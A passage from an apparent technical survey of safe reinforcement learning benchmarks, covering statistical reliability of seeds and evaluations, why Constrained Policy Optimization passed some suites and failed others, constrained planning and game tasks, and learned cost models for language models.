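At least one of the five runs therefore had more than twice the permitted cost. The same calculation shows that PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost averaged only 13.96 on Hopper, had at least one run with a cost of 35 or more. The SAC version of Yu and colleagues' new algorithm had at least one failed run on Swimmer, with a cost of at least 28. Readers can apply this check to any paper that gives a mean and standard deviation over seeds.

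To find how many seeds a reliable comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their algorithms, including unconstrained PPO, with 20 seeds on each of the eight level 1 environments, for a total of 1,280 training runs. They then calculated what the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval would be with fewer seeds. The half-width is the distance from the mean to either end of the interval, and they averaged it over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost.

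| Seeds | Half-width as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 22% |

The intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five seeds, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the intervals' half-width was about 5 per cent in the easiest tasks, Goal and Circle, and about 30 per cent in Push, Lift and Pathway. It stayed near 30 per cent on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether.

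The wider the interval, the further the average cost must be below the limit. With a half-width of 22 per cent of the average, the whole interval is below the limit of 25 only if the average is under about 20.5. With a half-width of 5 per cent, an average of 23.8 is enough.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be due to chance. In Push and in Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have known this from those three runs alone. Safety Gym's results use three seeds per environment. Averages over all 18 environments use 54 runs and are more dependable, but a claim about a single environment needs more seeds.

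### Evaluating on fresh episodes

Scores from the end of training come from a policy that was still changing, often with randomness added to its actions. The algorithm also used those episodes to adjust the policy and the weight on cost. A separate evaluation freezes the policy and runs it in newly generated layouts.

Papers are not always clear about whether their scores come from training or evaluation. Tomilin and colleagues say in one place that their final results are averages over 128 evaluation episodes, and in another that their reported rewards and costs are sums from training episodes. Simsir and colleagues run 20 evaluation episodes at regular intervals, but their summary of reward against cost averages the last ten logged points of training.

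The number of test episodes determines how firmly the designer can say that one policy meets the limit. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 22 over 128 episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 between episodes. A spread this large is plausible if most episodes are safe and a few go badly wrong. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true average is

$$22+1.645\times\frac{40}{\sqrt{128}}\approx 27.8.$$

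The measured average is within the limit of 25, but the data do not establish whether the true average is. If the average and spread stayed the same, the designer would need about 480 episodes to bring the upper bound down to 25. The formula assumes that the measured average follows a bell curve, so the real upper bound can be higher when rare disasters account for most of the cost.

Counting bad episodes calls for a different calculation. Suppose none of the 128 episodes exceeds the limit. If the true probability of exceeding it is $p$, the chance of seeing no such episode is $(1-p)^{128}$. This falls to 5 per cent when

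$$p=1-0.05^{1/128}\approx 0.023.$$

A policy that stays within the limit in all 128 episodes could therefore still exceed it in about 2.3 per cent of episodes. Those 128 episodes are enough to support a requirement that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed the limit, which needs only 59 episodes with no violations. A requirement of 1 per cent needs 299, and 0.1 per cent needs nearly 3,000. These numbers apply to a single policy in the kind of layouts tested.

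Small test samples also affect comparisons with people. Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with human players on HASARD, a suite of first-person video game tasks. The algorithm earned more reward than the human average in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limits. The human scores are averages over only ten episodes, whereas the algorithm's scores come from the end of training. In four of the six settings the algorithm led by less than 8 per cent, and in one of those four the scores were 243.30 and 243.09. The other two leads, of 27 and 79 per cent, are harder to attribute to chance.

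### Comparing algorithms

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the constraint above every agent that does not. If two agents both satisfy it after the same number of training steps, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Gronauer also ranks agents that satisfy the constraint above those that do not, but orders the satisfying agents by return alone.

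The two systems can disagree. Here are three invented agents with a limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes:

| Agent | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 0.060 |
| B | 18 | 22 | 0.024 |
| C | 30 | 26 | 0.020 |

Under Gronauer's rules, A ranks first. Under Ray and colleagues' rules, neither A nor B ranks above the other, because A has the higher return and B has the lower cost rate. C ranks last under both sets of rules because its final cost is one unsafe step over the limit, even though it has the highest return and the lowest cost rate. If training happened on a real robot, B would be the obvious choice, since A averaged 60 unsafe steps per training episode.

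A strict pass mark makes sense for true costs, but noise alone may push a measured cost over the limit to 26. This problem is common because constrained algorithms aim for the limit. In CRAX's easiest Goal task, where FOCOPS failed by 0.1 units of cost, five of the seven constrained methods had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. With ten seeds, the typical half-width for that task is about 5 per cent, or roughly 1.25 units. The results are therefore too imprecise to show which of the five met the limit, yet the strict rule passed three and failed two.

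A designer can avoid such arbitrary verdicts by allowing three outcomes. An algorithm meets the limit if the whole confidence interval for its cost is at or below it, and exceeds the limit if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is undecided. The designer can give algorithms a fair chance of a clear pass by training them with a slightly lower limit, such as 22, and testing them against 25. Training with a lower limit reduces reward somewhat, so every algorithm should get the same margin.

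Rankings can also depend on which environments are averaged. Ray and colleagues recommend SG6, a set of six Safety Gym environments, for researchers who cannot run all 18. Return and cost rate are again relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG6 | 0.380 | 0.323 | 0.565 | 0.322 |
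| All 18 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.265 |

If both algorithms count as satisfying the constraint, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian on SG6 because its cost rate is 0.001 lower. Over all 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so neither dominates. Four of the six environments in SG6 use the Point robot, compared with a third of the full set. Whether the algorithms satisfy the constraint is a matter of judgement, because their average violations are small but not zero. Ray and colleagues accept an average violation "within noise of zero" but do not say how large a violation that allows, so anyone using their rules should set a tolerance before seeing the results.

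## Why CPO passed some benchmarks and failed others

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published results for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on five sets of tasks. CPO stayed close to its limits on the first set, broke them almost everywhere on the second and met most of them on the third. On the last two, whether CPO passed depended on the task or the limit. Almost everything else about the tests also changed, including details of the algorithm.

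### The results from 2017 to 2024

Achiam and colleagues, who introduced CPO, tested it on the Circle task with a point mass, an Ant and a Humanoid, and on the Gather task with the point mass and the Ant. Each episode of point-mass Gather lasts 15 steps and has two apples and eight bombs. The limit of 0.1 allows about one bomb every ten episodes. The main baseline was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), run with the same trust-region updates as CPO.

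CPO's cost settled near the limit in all five tests and followed it almost exactly in the two point-mass tests. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it earlier. Starting PDO's weight at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce the return.

These tests included a safety margin that later benchmarks dropped. In every test except the point-mass version of Gather, CPO constrained a "shaped" cost, which is the real cost plus a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This estimate is never negative, so an agent whose shaped cost is at the limit has a real cost at or below the limit. The main comparison also used the shaped cost. In a separate test on the real cost, CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without shaping, and shaping removed most of the remaining error.

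**Safety Gym.** Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, was one of the authors, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm is an unlikely explanation. These are averages over 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
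| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its excess cost averaged 59 per cent of PPO's. Doggo accounts for 60 per cent of that average. With Point and Car alone, the figure would be 35.7 per cent, still far above that of either Lagrangian method.

Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests. They say their results contradict the 2017 paper. The contradiction is clearest for CPO, since PDO had also usually met its limits by the end of training there.

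In Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gronauer found that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the cost limit in 13 of 16 tasks. CPO passed all four Circle tasks. The other results are below. Each shows return as a share of unconstrained TRPO's return, followed in brackets by cost divided by the limit.

| Task | Ball | Car | Drone | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 0.71 (0.82) | 0.40 (0.82) | 0.51 (0.92) | 0.14 (0.57) |
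| Reach | 0.32 (0.99) | 0.04 (0.88) | 0.08 (1.21) | 0.32 (0.46) |
| Run | 0.18 (1.05) | 0.21 (1.02) | 0.35 (0.96) | 0.52 (0.98) |

The ranking by return also reversed. Over all 16 tasks, CPO averaged 35 per cent of TRPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 48 per cent. CPO had achieved the higher return in Safety Gym by breaking the limit, but here it mostly stayed within it.

**Safety-Gymnasium.** Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same ten tasks: their own, the Safety Gym code and Gronauer's code. All three exceeded the cost limit of 25 in all four navigation tasks. The table shows cost divided by the limit for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian in each of the three code bases.

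| Task | CPO: Ji | CPO: Safety Gym | CPO: Gronauer | TRPO-Lagrangian: Ji | TRPO-Lagrangian: Safety Gym | TRPO-Lagrangian: Gronauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| PointButton1 | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

In the six speed-limit tasks, CPO met the limit in 14 of 18 combinations of task and code. The type of task therefore mattered even when the code and the limit stayed the same.

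In the full benchmark, which used only Ji and colleagues' code, CPO met the limit in 15 of 40 navigation tasks and all six speed-limit tasks. Its disadvantage against TRPO-Lagrangian had almost disappeared, since each algorithm met the limit in 8 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks. But four of CPO's 15 navigation passes meant little, because it earned no more than 1 per cent of PPO's return. Three of those four tasks used Doggo, the robot CPO had the most trouble with in Safety Gym.

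**GUARD.** Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero, which neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods reliably achieved. These are results for the Goal task with eight danger zones:

| Robot | TRPO: cost | CPO: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | CPO: share of TRPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 99% |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 84% |
| Walker | 9.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 92% |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 22.1 | 2.1 | 82% |

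As in Safety Gym, CPO kept most of the return and much of the cost. Every policy in this table, including unconstrained TRPO's, would have passed with a cost limit of 25, so failures to meet the limit of zero are not comparable with failures in the other suites.

The newest of these results are from 2024. CRAX, the 2026 suite, does not include CPO among its eight algorithms, so it does not show how CPO compares with more recent methods.

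### What differed between the tests

| | CPO paper, 2017 | Safety Gym, 2019 | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022 | Safety-Gymnasium, 2023 | GUARD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Point mass, Ant, Humanoid | Point, Car, Doggo | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant | Five navigation robots; six bodies with speed limits | Nine robots, including arms and a drone |
| Environment | Circle, Gather | Goal, Button, Push | Circle, Gather, Reach, Run | Safety Gym's tasks, Circle, speed limits | Goal, Push, Chase, Defense |
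| Reward | Dense in Circle, sparse in Gather | Dense, plus bonuses for success | Dense, sparse or both | Dense, with bonuses in some tasks | Dense, with bonuses in some tasks |
| Constraint | Discounted cost, mostly shaped; limits from 0.1 to 10 | Plain cost; limit 25 | Plain cost; limits from 0.2 to 25 | Plain cost; limit 25 | Plain cost; limit 0 |
| Episodes per update | About 50 to 3,300 | 30 or 60 | At least 64 or 128 | 20 in Goal, Button and Push | 30 |
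| Tuning of CPO | Some settings chosen per task | By hand | Nine settings per task | One main set of values | Mostly shared settings |
| Evaluation | Throughout training | End of training | After training, without noise | Ten evaluation runs | Final training epoch |
| Result for CPO | Near the limit in all five tests | Over the limit almost everywhere | Within it in 13 of 16 | Within it in 15 of 40 navigation and 6 of 6 speed-limit tasks | Above zero in the four tests shown |

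The episode counts are the number of steps per update divided by the episode length.

The scoring rules do not explain the reversal between Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym. Applying Safety Gym's violation score to Gronauer's averages, with TRPO as the reference, gives about 0.01 for both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Scoring each run separately could raise these figures, but both are far below 0.593.

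### Approximation errors and harder environments

Approximation errors alone cannot explain CPO's Safety Gym results, because TRPO-Lagrangian makes similar approximations and still kept its violations close to zero. The results may differ because the two algorithms respond differently to recurring errors.

Suppose each CPO update targets a cost of 25, but the new policy's cost is always 15 higher than predicted. After measuring a cost of 40, CPO targets 25 again and gets 40 again. If it also overestimates the effect of its corrections by a factor of two, the cost settles at 55, which is 30 above the target, because each update removes half of the excess and adds 15. A Lagrangian method with the same errors would keep raising its weight on cost as long as the cost stayed above 25.

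Such a bias could plausibly arise because CPO searches for the update with the most reward among those that appear to meet the limit, and some appear to meet it only because of noise in the data. Small batches make this worse. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of 7.3, compared with 3.5 over 128 episodes.

Batch size alone cannot explain the results, though. CPO stayed close to its limit with the Humanoid at about 50 episodes per update but exceeded it with Doggo at 60. It also met the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium with batches of 20,000 steps. The speed-limit tasks have no randomly placed obstacles, and Ji and colleagues link the larger swings in navigation tasks to the randomness of those tasks.

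The contrast between navigation and speed limits supports the view that some environments are harder for CPO. But Gronauer's AntReach is a close match for Safety Gym's Doggo tasks, and CPO passed it easily:

| | Safety Gym, Doggo | Bullet-Safety-Gym, AntReach |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four legs, 12 controls | Four legs, 8 controls |
| Episode length and limit | 1,000 steps, 25 | 1,000 steps, 25 |
| Steps per update | 60,000 | 64,000 |
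| Total training steps | 100 million | 96 million |
| CPO's cost | Average excess slightly larger than PPO's | 0.46 times the limit |

In both suites the robot has to reach goals among obstacles. The robots' bodies and the obstacles still differ, but this comparison makes it less likely that harder environments alone caused CPO's failures.

### Exploration noise

During training, a policy adds random noise to its actions so that the agent tries new behaviour. Gronauer reduced this noise steadily to zero and considers this crucial for meeting the constraints. In Safety Gym, by contrast, he says CPO trained with constant noise and exceeded its limits. He also stresses that his version of CPO passed without cost shaping.

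Noise can affect cost. For example, a robot's intended path might stay 1 unit from a danger zone, while noise shifts the robot towards or away from the zone by an independent random amount at each step. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot enters the zone on about 23 of 1,000 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it almost never enters it.

Noise does not explain why only CPO failed in Safety Gym. CPO's cost measurements include the noise, so CPO should compensate with a wider margin, as the Lagrangian methods apparently did. In the 2017 tests, the noise level was learned, with no schedule forcing it to zero, and CPO still stayed near its limits.

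Reducing the noise also makes the updates smaller. For a policy that adds noise with variance $\varepsilon$ to each action, the trust region limits the change $\Delta$ in the intended action, averaged over the states visited, to

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2\varepsilon}\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon\delta}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, the largest permitted change falls to a tenth. CPO's predictions are more accurate for small changes, so Gronauer's noise schedule may have helped by reducing approximation errors. In that case, his explanation and the one from Ray and colleagues would partly describe the same effect.

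Evaluating without noise probably made little difference in Gronauer's tests, because almost no noise was left by the end of training. It could matter more for a policy trained with constant noise, and could sometimes make it perform worse. For example, a robot that relied on random movements to get away from an obstacle might stay stuck without them.

### Tuning

Gronauer's search covered two settings directly relevant to approximation errors. One was the trust-region size $\delta$, for which he tried 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. Achiam and colleagues used 0.01, as did Ji and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.02. CPO's theoretical bound on excess cost is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, other things being equal, so reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the bound by about 3.2.

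The other setting, $\lambda_c$, controls how much weight CPO gives to distant time steps in the recorded data when it estimates an action's effect on cost. Values near 1 give them more weight, which makes the estimate noisier. Achiam and colleagues found that a value of 1 made CPO greatly overestimate the cost gradient with the Ant and Humanoid and take unsafe steps. They used 0.5, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. Gronauer tried 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 on each task, while Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD used fixed values of 0.95 or more.

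An overestimated gradient might also explain an odd result in GUARD. With a limit of zero, CPO should ignore reward whenever it predicts that no permitted update can bring the cost to zero. Yet its return was 82 to 99 per cent of TRPO's in the four tests above. CPO may have wrongly predicted that a permitted update could bring the cost to zero, although a difference in the implementation could also have produced these returns.

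A few of CPO's 13 passes in the 16 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks may be due to luck in the search for settings, since eight of the passes had costs between 92 and 99 per cent of the limit. Luck is much less likely to explain the whole gap between these results and CPO's violations in almost all of Safety Gym.

Smaller and better-tuned updates seem the most promising of these explanations, because they address the weakness that Ray and colleagues identified. The results from Gronauer's code in Safety-Gymnasium do not settle whether this explanation is right. If those runs kept his noise schedule and small updates, they were not enough for navigation. If the runs did not keep them, the failures are what we would expect from his explanation.

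### An experiment to separate the causes

Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym differ in their agents' bodies, tasks, simulator, network size, noise schedule, tuning and evaluation, so the published averages can't show how much each difference affected CPO's results. The Safety Gym experiments also dropped the cost shaping used in the 2017 paper, but the environments changed at the same time, so the effect of cost shaping is unknown too.

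A designer could run CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal1 from Safety Gym and on BallReach and AntReach from Bullet-Safety-Gym. In each environment, the experiment would combine these choices in every possible way:

- **Noise and update size over time:** constant noise; noise variance that falls steadily to zero; or constant noise with $\delta$ falling to zero on the same schedule.
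- **Initial trust-region size:** 0.01 or 0.001.
- **Look-ahead setting for cost, $\lambda_c$:** 0.5 or 0.97.
- **Episodes per update:** 30 or 120, with the same number of updates.

The third noise option matters most because, by the formula above, it shrinks the permitted changes exactly as much as falling noise does but leaves the noise in place. If CPO passes with falling noise and fails with this option, the noise itself was the problem. If it passes with both, smaller updates are enough. If CPO fails with every combination in Safety Gym but passes in Bullet-Safety-Gym, the difference comes from the environments or robots.

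Running all 24 combinations with ten seeds for each algorithm in each environment would take 1,920 training runs, including 240 for CPO on PointGoal1. The designer should evaluate every final policy both with and without its training noise, and report the results for all the combinations instead of only the best one. Repeating the constant-noise runs with cost shaping would show whether the safety margin from 2017 is enough to bring CPO back within its limit.

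## Specifying scenarios outside robot simulation

The four parts of a scenario come from robotics, where the agent has a body and the cost counts events such as collisions. Researchers have since applied them to factories, power grids, video games and chatbots. In these settings it is less obvious which failures belong in the cost and what a limit on them means. For language models and unwritten rules, the cost function has to be learned from data.

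### Nine planning problems

Operations research uses mathematics to plan activities such as production, deliveries and power supply. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) turns nine such problems into CMDPs.

| Problem | What the agent decides | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Production scheduling (RTN) | Batch size for each production task | Stock outside its bounds, tasks without free equipment, impossible requests |
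| Production scheduling with machine choice (STN) | Batch size for each pair of task and machine | The same, for each machine |
| Unit commitment | Which generators run, and at what output | Switching too soon, changing output too fast, overloading lines |
| Grid expansion | Where to build generators, and flows between regions | Too many generators in a region, unmet demand |
| Blending | Purchases, sales and flows through blending tanks | Stock outside its bounds, products that miss their specification, filling and emptying a tank at once |
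| Inventory management | Orders along a supply chain | Oversized orders, stock outside its bounds, long backlogs |
| Grid storage | Generator output, battery use, deliberate power cuts | Values outside their limits, flows that do not balance |
| Maintenance scheduling | Compressor output, repairs, outside purchases | Late, early or interrupted repairs, supply that misses demand |
| Air separation | Hourly output of liquid gases | Overfull tanks, daily shortfalls |

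The suite's environments differ in what they treat as reward and what they treat as cost. Unmet electricity demand adds to the cost in grid expansion, but in unit commitment it only lowers the reward. An agent in unit commitment could therefore satisfy the constraint while leaving customers without power.

### Unit commitment in four parts

In the simpler version of unit commitment, the agent schedules five generators for 24 hours.

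| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent model | No body. Each hour, the policy sets an on/off switch and a power output for every generator. It observes their recent on/off history, their current output and a demand forecast. |
| Environment | The generators, the hourly demand, and a repair step that corrects impossible actions. An episode has 24 steps. |
| Reward structure | Minus the money spent on generation and start-ups, with penalties for unmet demand and for too little spare capacity |
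| Target constraint | A fixed penalty for each attempt to switch a generator too soon, plus a penalty proportional to any change in output beyond the permitted rate. The limit is 25 per episode. |

Ramanujam and colleagues also list shutdown expenses as part of the reward, but their formula for the total leaves them out, so anyone rebuilding the scenario should check the code.

Because of the repair step, this cost measures the violations a policy attempts, unlike a count of collisions that actually happened. Suppose a generator runs at 50 megawatts and can increase its output by at most 20 per hour. If the policy chooses an output of 90, the environment sets it to 70 and adds a cost for the excess of 20. If the policy tries to switch off a generator that must keep running, the environment leaves it on and adds the fixed penalty. A robot can enter a danger zone, but the simulated generator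 never exceeds its permitted rate.

A budget of 25 is hard to interpret here because one penalty factor multiplies both terms, so an illegal switch is penalized as much as one megawatt of excess. A real generator also could not carry out an impossible instruction, however few the policy had issued before. The natural limit is therefore zero, unless the repair step will also be present after deployment. In that case, the repair step is part of the controller, and a benchmark should report how often it intervenes.

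Mixed actions cause a separate difficulty. In maintenance scheduling, the policy outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each compressor, and the environment starts repairs if the number rounds to 1. Moving the output from 0.49 to 0.51 stops the compressor until the repairs are complete, while moving it from 0.30 to 0.48 changes nothing. Steering a robot slightly further left rarely has such an abrupt effect.

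### Which algorithms coped

A major advantage of planning problems as benchmarks is that a conventional optimisation program can often find the best solution that obeys every rule. In unit commitment, for example, the best possible schedule is known to cost 197,258, whereas in CRAX's Lift task nobody knew whether the limit was impossible to meet or the algorithms were weak.

| Algorithm | Money spent ÷ best possible | Constraint cost (limit 25) |
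|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.11 | 9.19 |
| FOCOPS | 1.12 | 0 |
| SAC-PID | 1.13 | 41.68 |
| CPO | 1.20 | 5.56 |
| CRPO | 1.20 | 8.55 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.51 | 153.06 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1.71 | 108 |
| P3O | 2.82 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first with a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, only FOCOPS and P3O pass, and P3O's spending was almost three times what was necessary. That total includes the penalties for unmet demand, which may account for much of the difference.

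The main results cover eight test cases from seven of the nine problems. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in five, CPO in four, and CRPO, P3O and FOCOPS in three each. The three algorithms that learn from stored experience did worst, with SAC-Lagrangian meeting the limit in two cases and SAC-PID and DDPG-Lagrangian in one each. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that old experience does not accurately reflect the current policy's costs.

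In inventory management, all eight algorithms met the constraint with a cost of zero, including SAC-Lagrangian, which lost 14,387 while CRPO earned 7,599. This is little evidence that the algorithms can enforce constraints, because the experiments include no agent trained on reward alone and so do not show whether this constraint binds.

No algorithm met the cost limit in blending, air separation or either production-scheduling problem. In blending, the five on-policy algorithms got almost no reward and still had costs between 180 and 270. SAC-Lagrangian got a reward of 524 with a cost of 33,597. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to rules under which a small change in an action can abruptly make it possible or impossible, and to costs that appear long after the decision that caused them, but they did not test these causes separately.

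The way actions are encoded may be another cause of the scheduling results. In RTN, four algorithms had a cost of exactly 71, although their rewards ranged from −12 to −33, which suggests a minimum cost that the policies could not get below. According to the published formulas, an output of −1 requests the smallest permitted batch, not an empty one. If that batch is above zero, a policy can hardly avoid requesting work from busy machines, and each such request adds cost. A designer could check this by running the optimal schedule through the environment. If its cost were above 25, the encoding would be at fault, not the algorithms.

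The scoring method can also hide failures. Ramanujam and colleagues scale reward and cost to between 0 and 1, combine them using every weighting from all cost to all reward, and rank first the algorithm that scores best over the widest range of weightings. In maintenance scheduling, this put SAC-PID and SAC-Lagrangian first, even though their cost was 11,461 and the limit was 25. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit with a cost of 19.85. The researchers acknowledge that the scaling can shrink large differences in violations.

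### First-person games

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of Doom, a 1990s shooting game. The agent receives first-person images of 160 by 120 pixels. Unlike the image policies in CRAX, its network has a memory, so it can in principle keep track of movement and of objects that are out of view.

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
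| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to a base | Carrying too much weight | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items on platforms | Standing on lava | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Damage from falls | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Collecting harmful items | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting moving enemies with rockets | Killing bystanders | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Killing bystanders or injuring itself | 5 |

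Higher levels change the rules as well as the numerical settings. In Remedy Rush, the lights go out periodically from level 2, and the agent must remember where things are or find night-vision goggles. Level 3 of Armament Burden adds pits of acid and worthless items that weigh the agent down.

The action space is a large part of the difficulty. Each task has a reduced set of at most 54 combinations of key presses, while the full game has 864, plus two continuous controls for aiming. With the full set, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on level 1 of Detonator's Dilemma fell from 21.5 to 5.0. In Precipice Plunge, the agent's cost rose from 45 to 76, so it went from passing to failing. Perception also contributes to the difficulty, as colouring each type of object uniformly on level 2 of Armament Burden raised PPO-PID's reward by 21 per cent at a similar cost.

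In the main experiments, six algorithms each trained for 500 million steps with five seeds. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO-PID as consistently meeting the constraints, but its average cost was within the limit in only 9 of the 18 combinations of task and level. In the other nine it was at most 5 per cent over. P3O stayed within the limit in ten, but its cost was more than eight times the limit on level 3 of Precipice Plunge. PPO-Cost, which uses a fixed penalty, stayed within the limit most often, in 11 of 18, but in two of those, both on level 3, its reward was below 0.1. A simple count of passes would rank PPO-Cost first and would not show that PPO-PID controlled cost much more evenly.

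Armament Burden shows that safety does not always reduce reward, because excess weight slows the agent down as well as adding cost. On level 2, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 4.2 at a cost of 99.6, while PPO-Cost earned 7.6 at a cost of 6.2. The constraint was binding in that PPO broke it, but PPO gained nothing by doing so. The penalty apparently helped the agent learn behavior that also raises reward.

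HASARD also includes a version with hard constraints, in which the environment severely punishes a forbidden action instead of repairing it, for instance by ending the episode when the agent touches lava. PPO-Lagrangian agents did almost nothing in five of the six tasks, with rewards between 0.01 and 1.15. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, they earned 194, compared with 38 for unconstrained PPO agents, whose episodes ended soon after their first leap. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and gradually reducing it to zero, but they did not try this.

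### Language models as agents

Constrained training of chatbots starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that this model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, uses separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is less harmful, and trains a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second.

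| Part | In a language model scenario |
|---|---|
| Agent model | The language model, which reads text and writes a response one word or word fragment at a time |
| Environment | A collection of prompts; there are no physical dynamics, and each new piece of text is simply added to what came before |
| Reward structure | The reward model's score for helpfulness |
| Target constraint | The cost model's score for harm, averaged over responses, with a limit such as 0 |

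For a language model, an episode can be a single response, so the starting distribution is the choice of prompts, which sets most of the conditions that the arena sets in robotics. If few prompts are likely to elicit harmful answers, a model trained only to be helpful may already meet the limit on harm.

As in robotics, a limit on the average can hide rare, serious harm, and here the negative scores of harmless responses can offset the high scores of harmful ones. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of responses that score above the limit, separately for ordinary prompts and for prompts designed to elicit harm.

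### Meeting a limit on a learned cost

A hand-written cost function can be wrong, and learning one from preferences adds a further source of error. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which finds scores $\hat C$ such that the probability of people preferring episode $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}}.$$

A larger gap in cost between two episodes means a more confident preference for the one with the lower cost. People can also label single episodes as safe or unsafe. Training then pushes the scores of safe episodes below 0 and those of unsafe episodes above 0, so 0 becomes the limit.

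Such a model can classify every episode correctly and still pass a policy that should fail, because the labels record only whether an episode was unsafe, not how unsafe it was. Suppose the true limit is 25. Eight episodes have a true cost of 10 and two have a cost of 150, so the average is 38 and the policy fails. The model scores the eight at −1 and the two at +2. These scores rank and classify all ten episodes correctly, but their average is −0.4, so the policy passes.

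Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, try to correct this underestimate. Their method, PbCRL, has three main additions:

- **A dead zone.** Training pushes unsafe episodes above a positive margin instead of just above 0. If this raised the two bad scores in the example to +5, the average would be +0.2 and the policy would fail.
- **A bonus for varied scores.** Nearly identical costs give the policy little guidance, so the cost model earns a small bonus for spreading them out.
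- **Updates during policy training.** The cost model learns from 18,000 labels beforehand and 2,000 on episodes from the policy in training. The method adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, where the true cost is available but hidden from the learner. The comparison method, PPO-BT, uses the standard Bradley–Terry model. Both methods had a limit of 0 on the learned cost.

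| Task | True limit | PPO-BT: learned cost | PPO-BT: true cost | PbCRL: learned cost | PbCRL: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 0.12 | 26.97 | 0.50 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 1.62 | 41.85 | −0.73 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | −0.51 | 50.78 | −0.12 | 37.51 |

In Button, PPO-BT met its learned limit while its true cost was 27 per cent too high. Its cost model distinguished safe from unsafe episodes with 82 per cent accuracy, slightly better than PbCRL's 80 per cent, so the problem would not have been apparent from accuracy alone.

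A learned cost can also be too strict. In Goal, the method of Chirra and colleagues had a learned cost of about 90, while the true cost was 8.2. Its return was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL.

These results probably make all the learned methods look better than they are. A program generated the labels from the true cost, so they contained none of the mistakes or disagreements of human labels. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation. A dead-zone margin of 1 worked well, whereas 2 made the agent too cautious.

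### Checking a learned cost independently

Chatbot responses have no hidden true cost to check against, so in a preliminary experiment Li and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge them. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on the Safe RLHF data. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the method's response.

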